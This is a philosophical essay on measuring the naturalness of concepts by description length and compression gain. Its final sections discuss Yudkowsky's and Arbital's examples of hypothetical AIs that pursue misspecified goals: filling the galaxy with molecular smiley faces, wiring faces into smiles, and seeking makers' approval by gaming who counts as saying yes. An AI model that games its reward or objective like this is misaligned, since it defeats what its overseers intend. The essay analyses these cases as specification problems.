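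Petersen then applies the three conditions to properties, which he treats as sets of possible objects. The set must take fewer bits to describe than its members would one by one. "Solid block or stretch of π" fails because describing the two sets separately takes just as few bits. "Solid block that ends before cell 55,510" fails because dropping the restriction gives a larger set with a shorter description. Petersen still measures definition length, but he compares it with the description lengths of the members and of alternative sets, and sets no absolute limit on it.

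Outside the toy world, condition 3 looks too strict. "Made of atoms" covers all the gold there is, and its definition is shorter than that of "made of atoms with 79 protons", so gold would not count as a property. Something Petersen mentions towards the end of the paper avoids this problem. A set S is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic* for an object x if

K(x) = K(S) + log2|S| + c

where |S| is the number of members of S and c is a constant. In words, describing the set and then picking x out of it costs no more than the shortest description of x. A broad category such as "made of atoms" is cheap to state, but it leaves a huge number of candidates to choose from. The theory set out in *Algorithmic Statistics* treats the set as the meaningful regularity in x and the choice within the set as the remaining detail. Petersen proves that a sufficient statistic for one of its own members is a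 property if it also meets condition 3. He suspected a closer connection but could not prove one.

### Whether savings pick out anything real

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that compression cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones, because any set of measurements is the sum of any pattern you like and some amount of noise. For example, oceanographers find several patterns in a single record of sea heights, each of which leaves a different amount of noise. The Earth's rotation produces an ellipsoid, and uneven gravity produces broad hills and valleys, which put mean sea level near Iceland about 150 metres above the level near Sri Lanka. Currents and tides produce smaller variations.

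Suppose a cause A produces a real pattern in one experiment, and this pattern gives the shortest description of the results. We could rearrange the other causes so that a bogus pattern gives the shortest description in a second experiment. A would still produce its own pattern, but the compression test would pick out the wrong one. McAllister concludes that every pattern has an equal claim to correspond to something in the world, since something must have caused every part of the data.

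Like the evaluator's rule in the warehouse, the example shows that compression gain depends on the body of data, but it doesn't follow that all patterns are equally natural. McAllister argues against a sharp division between real and unreal patterns, and he reasonably objects that any threshold for noise would be a convention. But patterns can be ranked by compression gain without a threshold. Most arbitrary patterns save nothing, because recording what they leave unexplained takes as many bits as recording the data, so they will rank at the bottom for nearly any large body of data.

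### When two learners find the same summary

If naturalness is relative to data, two learners with the same data should at least agree about which categories are natural. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions for such agreement. In the paper's example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender brings the kind of drink the customer expected. Both are idealised learners who look for the shortest description of what they observe. They have exchanged far too few examples to learn each other's categories from labels, so something else must explain why they group the drinks alike.

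Let each data point x1, …, xn be a string that describes one drink. A learner splits its description of the data into a summary Λ shared by all the drinks and a remainder φi for each one, so that a fixed machine can compute xi from Λ and φi.

*Mediation*: the summary and all the remainders together are close to the shortest description of the whole data set.

|Λ| + |φ1| + … + |φn| ≤ K(x1, …, xn) + ε

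Information that two drinks share must then be in Λ. If it were in their remainders, the description would contain it twice and would be too long.

*Redundancy*: for each drink taken alone, a summary Λ′ and a remainder φ′i are close to the shortest description of that drink.

|Λ′| + |φ′i| ≤ K(xi) + ε′ for every i

Λ′ can then contain only what every drink repeats, since anything else would be wasted bits in the description of some drink.

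If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x1, …, xn))

Two drinks are enough to show why. By redundancy, one can recover Λ′ from either drink. If Λ left out 300 bits of Λ′, someone who had Λ and described the drinks separately would have to include those 300 bits twice, and describing the drinks together would save 300 bits. But by mediation, describing them together can save at most about ε bits, so Λ cannot leave out much more than ε bits of Λ′.

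A string that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. If the customer and the bartender each find one, the result applies in both directions, so a short program can turn either summary into the other. When there are several types of drink, each learner looks for groups of drinks that each have a natural latent and share no information with one another. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because two drinks belong in the same group exactly when they share information.

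The result does not limit the length of Λ. A natural latent could be a million bits long, so this kind of naturalness is about compression rather than short definitions.

The conditions for a natural latent are demanding. Suppose that each of ten strings consists of the same random 1,000-bit passage followed by 500 random bits of its own. The shared passage is a natural latent. Now suppose that strings one and two also share 200 of their other bits, as two tigers from one litter share genes that other tigers lack. If the summary leaves out those 200 bits, mediation fails by 200 bits. If it includes them, redundancy fails by 200 bits for each of the other eight strings. Small families within a kind are therefore enough to make one condition or the other fail, and most real kinds contain such families.

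Each data point must also contain enough information to recover the whole summary. A warehouse object is only eleven bits long, so nobody could recover the 100 bits of cluster probabilities from a single object. If each data point were a delivery of several hundred A objects, cluster A would come much closer to meeting this condition.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that in general there may be no natural latent, but they expect natural latents in the real world, mainly because learners have background knowledge. Tigers and lions share a great deal, which violates the requirement that categories share nothing, but a learner whose model W already covers mammals can set that common part aside. All the lengths then become lengths given W. The two learners must share this background, and the proof also assumes that they use the same machine and observe the same drinks. Wentworth and Lorell call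 the assumption that the learners observe the same drinks their most egregious simplification.

The theorem also allows an error of some multiple of log K, and log K may be as large as 23 bits for ten million bits of data. A program to turn "green" into "grue" might fit within this allowance, since it only has to specify a date and swap two colours. So the customer and the bartender could have summaries that count as equivalent and still disagree about the first emerald examined after the date. The invented gap of 20 bits between "harms someone" and "causes tissue damage" is similar in size.

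The theorem supports part of Wentworth's broader *natural abstraction hypothesis*, according to which a wide range of learners in the same world will converge on roughly the same concepts, including many that people use. The theorem explains how learners could converge where natural latents exist. How often natural latents exist is an empirical question, and whether human values are among them is a separate question.

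### Orcs

Compression may also pick out categories that correspond to nothing. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, make this objection to Peter Gärdenfors's theory of concepts. Gärdenfors represents similarity as distance in a space of perceived qualities such as hue and brightness. He holds that a natural property occupies a convex region, so anything between two members is also a member. Green occupies such a region, but in a space that includes time, grue's region splits at the date in its definition. Igor Douven and Gärdenfors later added principles of mental economy, by which good concepts are informative and easy to remember and learn.

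Orcs, wizards and gods pass such tests because they are vivid, easy to learn and easy to tell apart, so the theory presumably counts them as natural. Scholz and Vosgerau conclude that the theory achieves what they call *cognitive sparseness*, picking out a small set of usable concepts from endlessly many gerrymandered ones, but does not guarantee that those concepts match anything objective.

Douven argued in 2024 that natural concepts can depend on minds and still be objective, because nobody chooses the rules that govern conceptual spaces. Scholz and Vosgerau accept that we don't control the rules but deny that this is enough for objectivity. We don't control our colour concepts, for example, yet they reflect the way people see as well as the surfaces they look at. Evolution doesn't guarantee that our concepts fit the world either, since it favours whatever aids survival, and false beliefs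 can aid survival.

Definition length also doesn't distinguish kinds that exist from kinds that don't. "Atom with 179 protons" is about as short as "atom with 79 protons", but the second describes gold and no known element fits the first.

Compression gain is a better criterion, provided that one specifies the data to be compressed. The concept of an orc does nothing to shorten a description of a wildlife survey, but it may greatly shorten a description of a shelf of fantasy novels, because a reader who knows that a character is an orc can guess his looks, his temper and whose side he is on. It would be a mistake to treat compression of the novels as evidence about animals, though a learner whose only data are novels and newspapers might find that mistake hard to avoid.

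Scholz and Vosgerau suggest grounding concepts in stable correlations between what we do and what we then perceive. Nobody can carry a rod crosswise through a gap narrower than its length, whatever the local customs, whereas eating spaghetti with a fork and spoon is a convention. On their view, scientists use measurement to find the correlations that depend least on us. In terms of compression, this means prioritising concepts that shorten the description of measurements.

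But a defender of premise 1 shouldn't then exclude all data about human beliefs and customs. Scholz and Vosgerau note that money exists only because people have certain beliefs, and the same could be said of democracy. Both concepts save many bits in a description of what people do. If we ignored those savings, much of economics would score badly along with norms.

### Whether natural concepts are better ones

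Premise 1 would matter less if natural concepts had no advantage for someone trying to understand the world. Pérez Carballo argues that naturalness is not what makes one concept epistemically better than another. He means naturalness in roughly Lewis's sense, which does not refer to what anyone knows or wants to know, and he grants for the sake of argument that it exists.

Good concepts help to explain what needs explaining, and some facts need it more than others. People ask why if three sisters win the three prizes in a raffle, but not if three strangers do. On most accounts, this difference depends on what the people asking already believe. A perfectly natural property might never help to explain anything that needs explaining, and its concept would then have little to recommend it.

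Mathematics provides another case. A two-player game that cannot end in a draw is *determined* if one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. This concept has been very fruitful in set theory, where it connected two branches that had seemed unrelated. The usual explanation is that a kind like metal is fruitful because of causes, such as the free electrons that help to keep conductivity, malleability and shininess together. Nothing causal keeps mathematical properties together, so the fruitfulness of a mathematical concept needs a different explanation, and Pérez Carballo knows of no account of naturalness that supplies one.

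His third case is hardness. Engineers test it by scratching, denting or tapping, depending on the material, and two tests can rank the same pieces of steel differently. There may be no single property of hardness to assess for naturalness, yet the concept is plainly useful.

Pérez Carballo says none of these arguments is decisive. A defender of naturalness can hold that mathematical properties are natural in their own way, or that "hardness" expresses several concepts, one for each test. He doubts the second reply because engineers speak of different kinds of hardness, while nobody would seriously describe river banks and savings banks as two kinds of bank. He also thinks the concept is valuable partly because of how its uses connect.

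These cases count more against Lewis's ranking than against compression gain. "Hard" can save bits in a description of materials even if it tracks different properties in steel and rubber. But compression gain doesn't explain the value of "determined" as easily. A short program that works through all the proofs from the axioms will eventually print every theorem they imply without using the concept. "Determined" shortens the work of mathematicians, who cannot run that program for long enough.

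Compression gives every bit the same weight, so it ranks a concept that saves a million bits in describing the grain of a wooden floor above one that saves a thousand in describing which mushrooms are poisonous. Learners with limited memory and something at stake would prefer the concept for poisonous mushrooms.

### What premise 1 should say

Of the three quantities, compression gain best deserves to be called "naturalness". It ranks tigers above teapots with an even number of electrons, and it assigns no naturalness to feature eleven. Definition length gets both cases wrong and belongs in the account only as a penalty. Conditional complexity measures how easily a learner can pick out a concept it already has, not how natural the concept is. Ten bits or fewer were enough to pick out each of the four categories in the warehouse, including the useless one.

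Premise 1 should therefore be that a concept is natural, relative to a body of data and a baseline code, to the degree that using it shortens the total description of the data, including the bits needed to define the concept. This notion is weaker than Lewis's. It makes naturalness depend on the code's vocabulary and the choice of data, and it leaves out how much anyone cares about the bits saved.

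After this revision, the defender can no longer support premise 2 by claiming that harm and fairness have long definitions, because "tiger" has one too. The defender has to show that harm and fairness save few bits, and specify on which data. Premise 3 also needs more support. When a learner with a simplicity prior chooses between two boundaries that fit its labels, it penalises the length of each boundary and ignores how much else the boundary would help to describe. Naturalness and the learner's preference could be the same thing under the old premise 1, although tigers would then count as unnatural. Because the two can differ under the new premise, the defender has to explain why learners would favour the concepts that save the most bits.

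## Natural kinds and artefacts measured by description length

The first half of premise 2 is that natural kinds and many artefact kinds do well on description length, which under the revised premise 1 means that they save bits. But much of this claim's appeal comes from kinds that also have short definitions, above all gold.

### Gold

In the language of chemistry, a thing is gold if its atoms have 79 protons. There are 118 known elements, so a language that already has a word for proton count needs about seven bits to single one out. The definition is this short partly because protons come in whole numbers. One suggested mark of natural kinds, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nothing lies between one kind and the next. For example, no atom falls between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. A boundary on a continuous scale, such as the one between hills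 and mountains, also needs a threshold, and each extra binary digit of precision adds a bit to the definition.

A learner that sees only photographs cannot express proton count in its language, which describes a picture as, say, a million pixels with 24 bits of colour each. A program that recognises gold in such pictures has to handle rings, nuggets, dust, candlelight and shadow. No program, however long, can classify every picture correctly, because a solid gold bar and a gilded tungsten bar can produce the same photograph. Gold therefore has no definition in this language, and the learner has to settle for a proxy such as "shiny yellow metal", which is short and fits nearly every labelled picture. It will draw the wrong boundary around gold for much the same reason that the argument gives for harm.

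The concept "gold" gives a large compression gain on data about chemistry, but almost none on a description of somebody's holiday photographs. Suppose a laboratory measures twenty properties of each of 1,000 pure gold samples, such as density and melting point, and records each reading in eight bits. Listing the readings takes 160,000 bits. If the samples all give the same readings, the laboratory can state them once, in 160 bits, and then label each sample "gold" in seven bits. This takes 7,160 bits in total, a saving of nearly 153,000.

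Given a model W that contains the periodic table, specifying gold still takes about seven bits. Describing the table takes far more bits, but a learner that has it can use it for all 118 elements.

The short definitions of chemistry do not always match the concepts people use. Khalidi describes experiments by the psychologist Barbara Malt in which adults refused to call tea or saliva water, though they believed both to be almost entirely H2O. They accepted sewer water and radiator water as water, though they thought these contained much less H2O. This suggests that "water" does not simply mean H2O. Where a liquid comes from and what it is for seem to affect the judgement too. For a learner trained on people's labels, "H2O" would therefore be the proxy, and the intended concept would have the longer definition.

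### Species

No single property defines tigers the way atomic number 79 defines gold. A white, three-legged tiger that has never hunted is still a tiger, and most other typical tiger properties have exceptions too. On Richard Boyd's account, a kind is a *homeostatic property cluster*. Its members tend to share many properties, none of which need be necessary, and some causal mechanism keeps those properties together. In tigers, the mechanism includes interbreeding and inheritance. Khalidi finds loose clusters more plausible than essences for most kinds, but adds that the properties may be causally connected in some way other than through a common mechanism.

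A definition of such a cluster has to list the properties, weight each one and set a threshold. Using a genome instead would not obviously make the definition shorter. A tiger's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, or nearly five billion bits at two bits per letter. Compression would reduce that figure, but one tiger's genome still wouldn't determine how much another animal's could differ before that animal no longer counted as a tiger.

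The compression gain is large because one label helps to predict many features, as with cluster A in the warehouse. Boyd's mechanism also gives a reason to expect the saving to last. Tigers inherit their stripes and teeth together, so the concept should still save bits in a survey of a different forest. A coincidence in a small survey can save bits too, for example if all the animals with torn ears happen to live near the river, but that pattern may not recur next year.

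The conditional complexity of the tiger given W is low. If W lists the roughly 6,500 living species of mammal, thirteen bits are enough to select the tiger. But the list depends on how biologists divide animals into species, and Dupré argues that they have several equally legitimate ways of doing so.

Whether a category shortens a description also depends on the data being described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biologists no longer believe reptiles form a natural kind. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, so a compressed record of genomes would group crocodiles with birds. But the category "reptile" would shorten a zookeeper's records of heating, feeding and skin care. By the revised premise 1, reptiles are natural relative to the zookeeper's records but much less so relative to the genomes.

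### Jade

Jade is one name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Picking one mineral from a list of 6,000 takes about 13 bits, and picking a pair takes about 24. "Jadeite or nephrite" is therefore as short a definition as "talc or quartz", and both are far shorter than any definition of a tiger.

The category "jade" doesn't shorten a description of mineral data any more than its two component categories, jadeite and nephrite, already do. Someone who knows that a stone is jade still needs another bit to specify which of the two minerals it is before they can infer its chemical composition and crystal structure. The category "solid block or stretch of π" in Petersen's toy world fails to shorten descriptions for the same reason.

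The result changes if the data are museum catalogues or carvers' accounts. People have carved both minerals into similar ornaments and prized them under one name, so "jade" helps predict an object's shape, its price and what the catalogue compares it with. This compression depends on what people noticed and wanted. Given a W that contains the English vocabulary, and equally long codes for all three words, jade also takes no more bits to pick out than gold or tigers.

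The tiger has by far the longest definition of the three categories. Jade is not a natural kind, but its definition is nearly as short as gold's. Compression gain ranks the three more sensibly, provided the data describe animals and minerals rather than what people do with them.

### Three accounts of artefacts

The properties of chairs and boats cluster together partly because of people's plans. According to the psychologists Kelemen and Carey (2007), adults understand artefacts through a version of what Daniel Dennett called the *design stance*, in which a designer creates a thing to fulfil some function and that intended function explains its other properties. A chair's height, strength and flat seat go together because someone meant people to sit on it, much as a tiger's properties go together because of breeding and inheritance.

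"Made for one person to sit on" is a very short definition of a chair if the description language can refer to purposes. But it is too broad, since stools and bicycle saddles also meet it.

A second account defines an artefact kind by the maker's intention to make a thing of that kind. Koslicki attributes views of this type to several philosophers, including Thomasson. "Whatever somebody successfully meant to be a chair" is also short, but it uses the word "chair". The bits that separate chairs from stools are still needed, and on this account they are in the maker's idea of a chair. The definition is therefore short only for a learner whose W includes what makers have in mind.

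On a similarity account, a thing is a chair if it is similar enough to typical chairs. The definition has the same form as the one for tigers, with a list of features, their weights and a threshold. It needs no model of anyone's purposes, but it doesn't explain why the features occur together.

### Whether function fixes the name

If function defined artefact categories, it would be both necessary and sufficient for membership. Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested each requirement separately. They first asked people to describe the functions of common artefacts precisely enough to tell them apart from similar things, then checked that other people could name each category from that description. Twelve categories also passed a similar check on descriptions of their appearance.

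To test whether function is enough to place an object in a category, Malt and Johnson kept each function and changed the appearance in ways that would still let the object work. One object, which kept the arms and upper body warm when worn over a shirt, was made of rubber and had buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves. Forty people rated whether objects belonged to the category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"), with 4 meaning "can't decide". Objects with a normal appearance averaged 6.58, while the unusual ones averaged 4.35. Five of the twelve unusual objects scored below 4, although each had the function of its category.

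To test necessity, they kept the appearance and changed the function. The boat was always wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but its purpose varied. It could carry people for work or recreation, hold prisoners offshore, transport marine animals, or collect samples with no people allowed on board. Fifty-six people rated objects of these kinds:

| Stated function | Average rating | Objects rated above 4 |
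|---|---|---|
| Related to the usual one | 5.17 of 7 | 11 of 12 |
| Bizarre | 4.67 of 7 | 9 of 12 |
| Incompatible with the usual one | 4.14 of 7 | 7 of 12 |

Objects with their usual function averaged 6.54, so function affected the ratings. But most objects that could not serve the usual function still scored above the midpoint.

Malt and Johnson's evidence that something can be a boat without having the usual function of boats is weaker than it looks, because a vessel that carries instruments across water still does much of what boats do. They anticipate this objection and reply that if a boat's function is to carry or suspend anything above water, then rafts and life preservers have the same function, so function no longer distinguishes boats from them. This is a good argument against defining boats by function alone. But a definition could combine a broad function with a typical shape,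 and it might still be fairly short.

The experiments also do not directly test the maker's-intention account. The descriptions specify what the sampling vessel is for, but its makers might well have intended to build a boat. Lance Rips had earlier found that people tend to classify an umbrella-like object as a lampshade if they read that someone made it for use as one, so information about an object's origin can outweigh its appearance. The philosopher Nanay argues in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal* that rejecting certain accounts of function would remove some of the dispute.

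In 1999 Malt, Steven Sloman and three colleagues turned from imaginary objects to ordinary containers such as bottles and jars. They compared how speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish named the containers with how they sorted them by similarity. Speakers of the three languages grouped the containers differently by name but largely agreed about which ones were alike. Ameel, Storms and colleagues found the same pattern among Dutch-speaking and French-speaking Belgians.

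A definition of "bottle" therefore has to include some facts about English that studying the containers would not reveal. Suppose the English word and its closest Spanish counterpart differ on ten containers out of sixty. If no rule predicts which ten, listing them takes about 36 bits, more than the 20 bits that separated "harms someone" from "causes tissue damage" in the opening illustration. The similarity judgements, which vary less between languages, may better indicate which categories compress descriptions of the containers themselves.

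Definition length is also harder to specify for artefacts than for gold, because measuring it requires a right answer for every case. Malt and Johnson report that people are more willing to say "you can call it whichever you want" about a hard-to-classify artefact than about a hard-to-classify natural kind. People regard a penguin as a full-fledged bird but a lamp as only marginally furniture. A program that is allowed to leave such cases open can be shorter than one that has to decide them all.

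### Purposes as part of the language

A program that recognises chairs by shape has to include thrones, deckchairs and dentists' chairs while excluding low tables. If the program can refer to purposes, one line can classify most of these cases. The line is short because W contains a model of people, including the facts that their knees bend and their legs get tired. That model is enormous, but it also shortens the descriptions of doors, spoons and stairs, much as the periodic table shortens the description of every element.

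Artefact kinds owe much of their short description length to human purposes. If people had never existed, gold atoms would still have 79 protons, but a chair-shaped rock would not be a chair. But a category can depend on people without being arbitrary. According to Khalidi, many philosophers accept hand axes and canoes as possible natural kinds. He also points out that marriage is a convention, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy and imprisonment rates. Categories that people create can therefore shorten the description of facts that are not conventions.

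A purpose can also make a category short to describe even if the category doesn't help compress descriptions of the objects themselves. Khalidi mentions "things to take from one's home during a fire", which need not have anything else in common. A cat, a passport and a photograph album differ in shape, material and origin. But anyone with a good model of the householder could produce most of the list from that phrase, which would also shorten a description of what people carry out of burning houses.

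Artefact kinds are closer to natural kinds than this class is, because things made for the same purpose usually have similar shapes. Artefact kinds also depend less on values than harm does. One can say what a thumbscrew is for without deciding whether anybody should use it. Functions do imply a standard of success, since a chair that collapses is a bad chair, but that standard comes from the purpose and does not settle whether the purpose is worthwhile.

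This is a difficulty for defenders of premise 2. "Chair" has a short description only if the learner is given a model of human purposes, and the learner must then keep that model when the descriptions of harm and fairness are measured. Without the model, descriptions of norms may become very long, but so do descriptions of chairs. The comparison between gold and harm is unaffected by this objection, but the comparison between artefacts and harm needs a difference in description length that remains when both descriptions can use the same model of people.

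### Whether separately trained networks agree

If the categories "tiger" and "chair" shorten almost anyone's description of the world, learners trained separately should arrive at similar groupings. The theorem about natural latents gave conditions under which idealised learners would do so, and we can study neural networks to see whether real learners do too.

A neural network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that there is an ideal representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world, and that networks' representations converge on it as the networks grow and improve. They should converge even if the networks have different architectures and tasks, and even if one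 learns from images and another from text.

The numbers in two networks are not directly comparable, so researchers compare which items are close together in each. For example, they might take 1,000 captioned photographs, list each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language network, and count the matches. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of the entries by luck. The original evidence for the hypothesis was that this overlap increased as models became more capable.

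*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. Let K and L be the two networks' tables of similarities between items, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of items i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can raise such scores without increasing agreement. In a very wide network, random points are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated tables can look alike because each item resembles only itself. Depth matters if a researcher reports the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 32-layer networks have 1,024, so a high score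 by chance is more likely with the deeper networks.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly mismatched items. Most of the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA then disappeared. Items still had similar sets of neighbours across networks, even between vision and language, but the distances to those neighbours did not match.

Researchers disagree about what this result means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the correction itself can remove the growth in CKA when applied to the highest score over many layers. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question, and adds that the hypothesis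 claims a very demanding form of agreement, while neighbour overlap is one of the least demanding.

Shared architecture could explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. It concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from their architecture and the statistics of their data. The numbers are consistent with the first conclusion but don't establish the second. Untrained models may agree because they preserve superficial features of the input, such as which sentences share words. Trained models could agree less overall but about more interesting things. The paper also found that convergence was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so agreement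 is a poor sign of accuracy.

### The world, the data or the labels

Neighbour agreement has the best support so far, but it has more than one possible source. Photographs of tigers resemble one another partly because tigers do, and to that extent two networks that group them together have both learned something about animals. But people also took most of the photographs, at human scale and of things that interested them, and wrote the captions. A vision network and a language network can therefore both reflect human selection even if their training data have no files in common.

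Comparing networks with brains may not distinguish between these explanations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues that if brains share the ideal representation, whatever makes networks converge should also bring them closer to brain activity. But human brains, like networks, learn from human surroundings and language, so a match between a brain and a network could have the same source as a match between two networks.

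*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence. Part of its case is the *disjunction problem*. If a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it might represent horses, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night", and the correlation alone doesn't settle which. Jade raises a similar problem for groupings. Two networks trained on museum catalogues would probably both put jadeite next to nephrite, but their agreement would not be evidence that jade is one mineral.

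One could separate the influence of labels from that of the objects by training one network on pictures with English captions and another on the same pictures with Chinese captions. If captions shape the groupings, the networks should disagree about containers that English and Chinese speakers group differently by name. If the objects' appearance and use shape the groupings, the networks should agree, as the speakers did when they sorted by similarity. Giving the networks different pictures as well would then test how much of the agreement comes from shared data.

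Convergence would support the argument about norms only if networks agreed more about kinds than about norms, and these results don't include that comparison. If the agreement comes from human writing, there is little reason to expect such a difference, because people write about injury and unfairness at least as readily as about gold.

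## The argument that normative categories take long descriptions

The other half of premise 2 is that normative categories take long descriptions. Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in two 2008 essays, though without counting bits. He starts with a category anyone can test by experiment, changes the cases step by step, and looks for the point at which experiments can no longer determine where the boundary goes.

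### From poison to persons

Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots, water and oxygen are not. It would be hard to find what the poisons have in common by examining the substances alone, because the category depends on their effects. A substance is a fatal poison if giving it to a person kills them. This definition needs qualifying, since a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal. The dose must be too small to crush or choke anyone, and it must kill by disrupting the body's chemistry.

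At this stage Yudkowsky still counts "poison" as a natural category. The boundary between poisons and other substances may be very irregular, because bodies react to chemicals in complicated ways, but the definition relies on the difference between living and dead people, which is usually clear. A learner whose model W covers human biology can use the definition to classify substances that nobody has labelled, and an experiment can test the result.

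Suppose a new poison destroys one kidney. It is dangerous but not fatal, because people can live with the other kidney. Another poison destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough of the brainstem to keep the body breathing while a hospital feeds it. Yudkowsky expects his reader to call the brain poison fatal. Yet both poisons destroy an organ and leave a breathing body. He argues that we call only the brain poison fatal because we care far more about brains than about kidneys, not because prediction requires the distinction.

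This argument is too quick. Losing a brain changes what a person will do much more than losing a kidney does, so a learner that only predicted behaviour would also distinguish the two. But predicting behaviour doesn't require calling the result "death". In an ordinary death, breathing, warmth and speech all stop at about the same time, so one label covers them. The brain poison permanently stops speech but leaves the patient warm and breathing. Once the learner has recorded this, adding "dead" or "alive" doesn't help it predict anything more about the patient's body.

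Real patients can be harder to classify. Terri Schiavo was an American woman who spent fifteen years in a vegetative state before doctors removed her feeding tube in 2005, after a long legal dispute. Tests could establish how much of her cortex remained or whether she could solve a mathematical problem, but whether removing the tube was murder depended partly on whether those were the facts that mattered, which the tests could not settle. Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. One of his examples is "true happiness", since whether someone is truly happy while electrodes permanently stimulate her pleasure centre depends largely on whether that kind of pleasure is worth having.

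None of this shows that the boundary takes many bits to state. "The whole brain has irreversibly stopped working" is a short definition of death for a learner that knows anatomy, and so is "the cortex has irreversibly stopped working". Part of the brain poison victim's brainstem still works, so the victim is alive under the whole-brain rule, which is roughly the standard in American law, but dead under the cortex rule. Choosing between these two rules takes one bit, even if people disagree strongly about which is right.

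### Paperclips and smiles

A category can be natural for one purpose and unnatural for another. We can settle whether an odd bit of wire is a paperclip by seeing whether it holds papers together, because nobody values paperclips for their own sake. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its makers train it on labelled examples, including near misses such as staples, and it then classifies further examples correctly. Later it can build paperclips the size of molecules. Its makers never thought of these. If they had, they would have decided after some agonising that the tiny objects didn't count, but no test on the objects could reveal that decision.

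The system could ask the makers whether something is a paperclip, but if its goal is to hear them say yes, it needs boundaries for who counts as a maker and what counts as hearing yes. A forecaster can leave a boundary vague where no cases occur and settle it if they turn up, but a system that pursues a goal may produce the unsettled cases itself, especially if they are easy to make.

In the second essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky criticises the use of simple words to specify all the behaviour a designer wants from an AI. His main example comes from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines should first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. If its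 training data consist of three human smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative, the labels fit "human smile" and "anything smile-shaped" equally well.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face. He added in an email of June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a human. By then he had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning from whether the people it recognises agree with it.

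Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as somebody wants. Any program can tell a smiley from a face by checking whether two image files are identical, but this doesn't determine whether the smiley belongs in the category. A smile on a face half paralysed by a stroke is also easy to tell from an ordinary smile, and it does belong. Yudkowsky added that a neural network the size of a planet, given the same examples, would make the same mistake as a small one. He thought the revised design only moved the problem to recognising agreement, since tiny speakers chirping approval might count.

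Yudkowsky is right about the difference, but his claim about the planet-sized network holds only if the network learns solely from the labelled examples. A machine that could rebuild the galaxy would presumably have a detailed model of people, including what they want from smiles, so Hibbard's complaint has some force. But the machine might not use that model when it interpreted the labels, just as the clerk who knew that losing a job harms people could still decide that "harm" on her form meant tissue damage.

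The smileys are also weak evidence of length, because adding "on a living person" excludes them all. The example gets stronger later in the essay, where even a machine with exactly Hibbard's boundary for human smiles might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. One could require that happiness cause the smile, but then excluding the electrodes takes another clause. If each repair leads to a new exception and no principle generates the exceptions, the definition will be long.

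Yudkowsky suggests two reasons why people underestimate how long these descriptions are. People are aware of their judgement that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, but not of the values that produced it, so the concept seems simpler than it is. They also judge ways of extending a concept by their own preferences, so an extension they don't want looks like a mistake that no intelligent machine would make. These may be good explanations of overconfidence, but they don't establish how many bits it takes to describe the hidden values.

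### Value-laden categories

Arbital, an online encyclopaedia about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a more general version of the argument. Its article *Value-laden* calls a category value-laden if an agent couldn't reliably work out the category's boundary without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. For example, people may agree about everything vodka does to the body and still disagree about whether it is a poison.

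The article's longest example is an AI that has to cure cancer without any important side effects. If the cure raises the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, most people won't mind. If it raises serotonin by 5% and this changes the patient's mood, they probably will. The AI may predict both changes perfectly but fail to identify which one matters. According to Arbital, describing which side effects count as important could take a long message, even in the AI's own rich factual language. In the notation used here, K(c|W) is large even if W is an excellent model of the facts.

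"Any side effect" should be much easier to describe, and Arbital recommends using such broad categories where possible. It compares them to a library of every possible book, which contains less information than a library with a single book. Suppose W tracks 1,000 variables in the body and 30 of them matter. Saying "all of them" takes a few bits, whereas picking out an arbitrary 30 takes about 190. But if those 30 matter because they affect how the patient feels or how long she lives, a short phrase picks them out.

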